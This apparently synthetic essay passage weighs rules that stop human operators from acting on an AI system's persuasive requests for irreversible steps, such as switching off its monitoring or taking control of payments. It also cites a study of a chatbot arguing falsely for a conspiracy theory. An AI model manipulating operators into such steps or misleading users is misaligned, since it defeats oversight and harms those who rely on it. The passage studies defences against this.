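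The main objection to a rule of refusal is that it turns every correct warning it covers into a lost warning. Refusing to act can also do harm. Alexander could safely keep believing the historians, but an engineer who ignores all warnings will release the faulty software. Assuming a d′ of 0 is also too pessimistic for many subjects. In the quiz described earlier, people followed Claude much more often when it argued for the correct answer. Alexander himself sees a harm to society, because only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

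A narrower rule avoids most of this harm. It might cover only a few irreversible actions, such as giving the AI system control of live payments, switching off its monitoring or deleting the only backup. If the system requests one of these actions in 2 of the 50 correct warnings in the running example, the operator loses at most those two and can judge the other 48 in the usual way. The rule also removes the reward for manipulating people into these actions, which matters most when the gain from one success is so large that penalties would not deter an attempt.

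Such a rule need not stop anyone from investigating. If the system reports that the monitor is corrupting the logs, an engineer can inspect the logs and bring the findings to whoever is responsible for the monitor. The rule only prevents the argument from being enough on its own. It must also cover requests for exceptions, or a persuasive system could argue for one. In an emergency, the rule may do more harm than good, so the company should decide beforehand which limited steps operators may take immediately.

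Some people expect ordinary institutions to contain the danger without special rules. Governments already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. Ministers often trust them too much or too little, but other advisers disagree, and important decisions usually need more than one person's consent. Similarly, Alexander notes that doctors often ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them and expert bodies have reviewed the results.

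Costello and colleagues' results give this view some support. When a second chatbot corrected a first chatbot's false claims for a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants learned that the first chatbot had misled them, which an operator would seldom be told. Correction also depends on the second adviser having independent information. If the same AI system wrote the warning, the summary on the manager's desk and the expert's briefing note, their agreement adds almost no evidence. For the few actions covered by a rule of refusal, the payments company could require approval from someone who has examined the evidence without that system's help.
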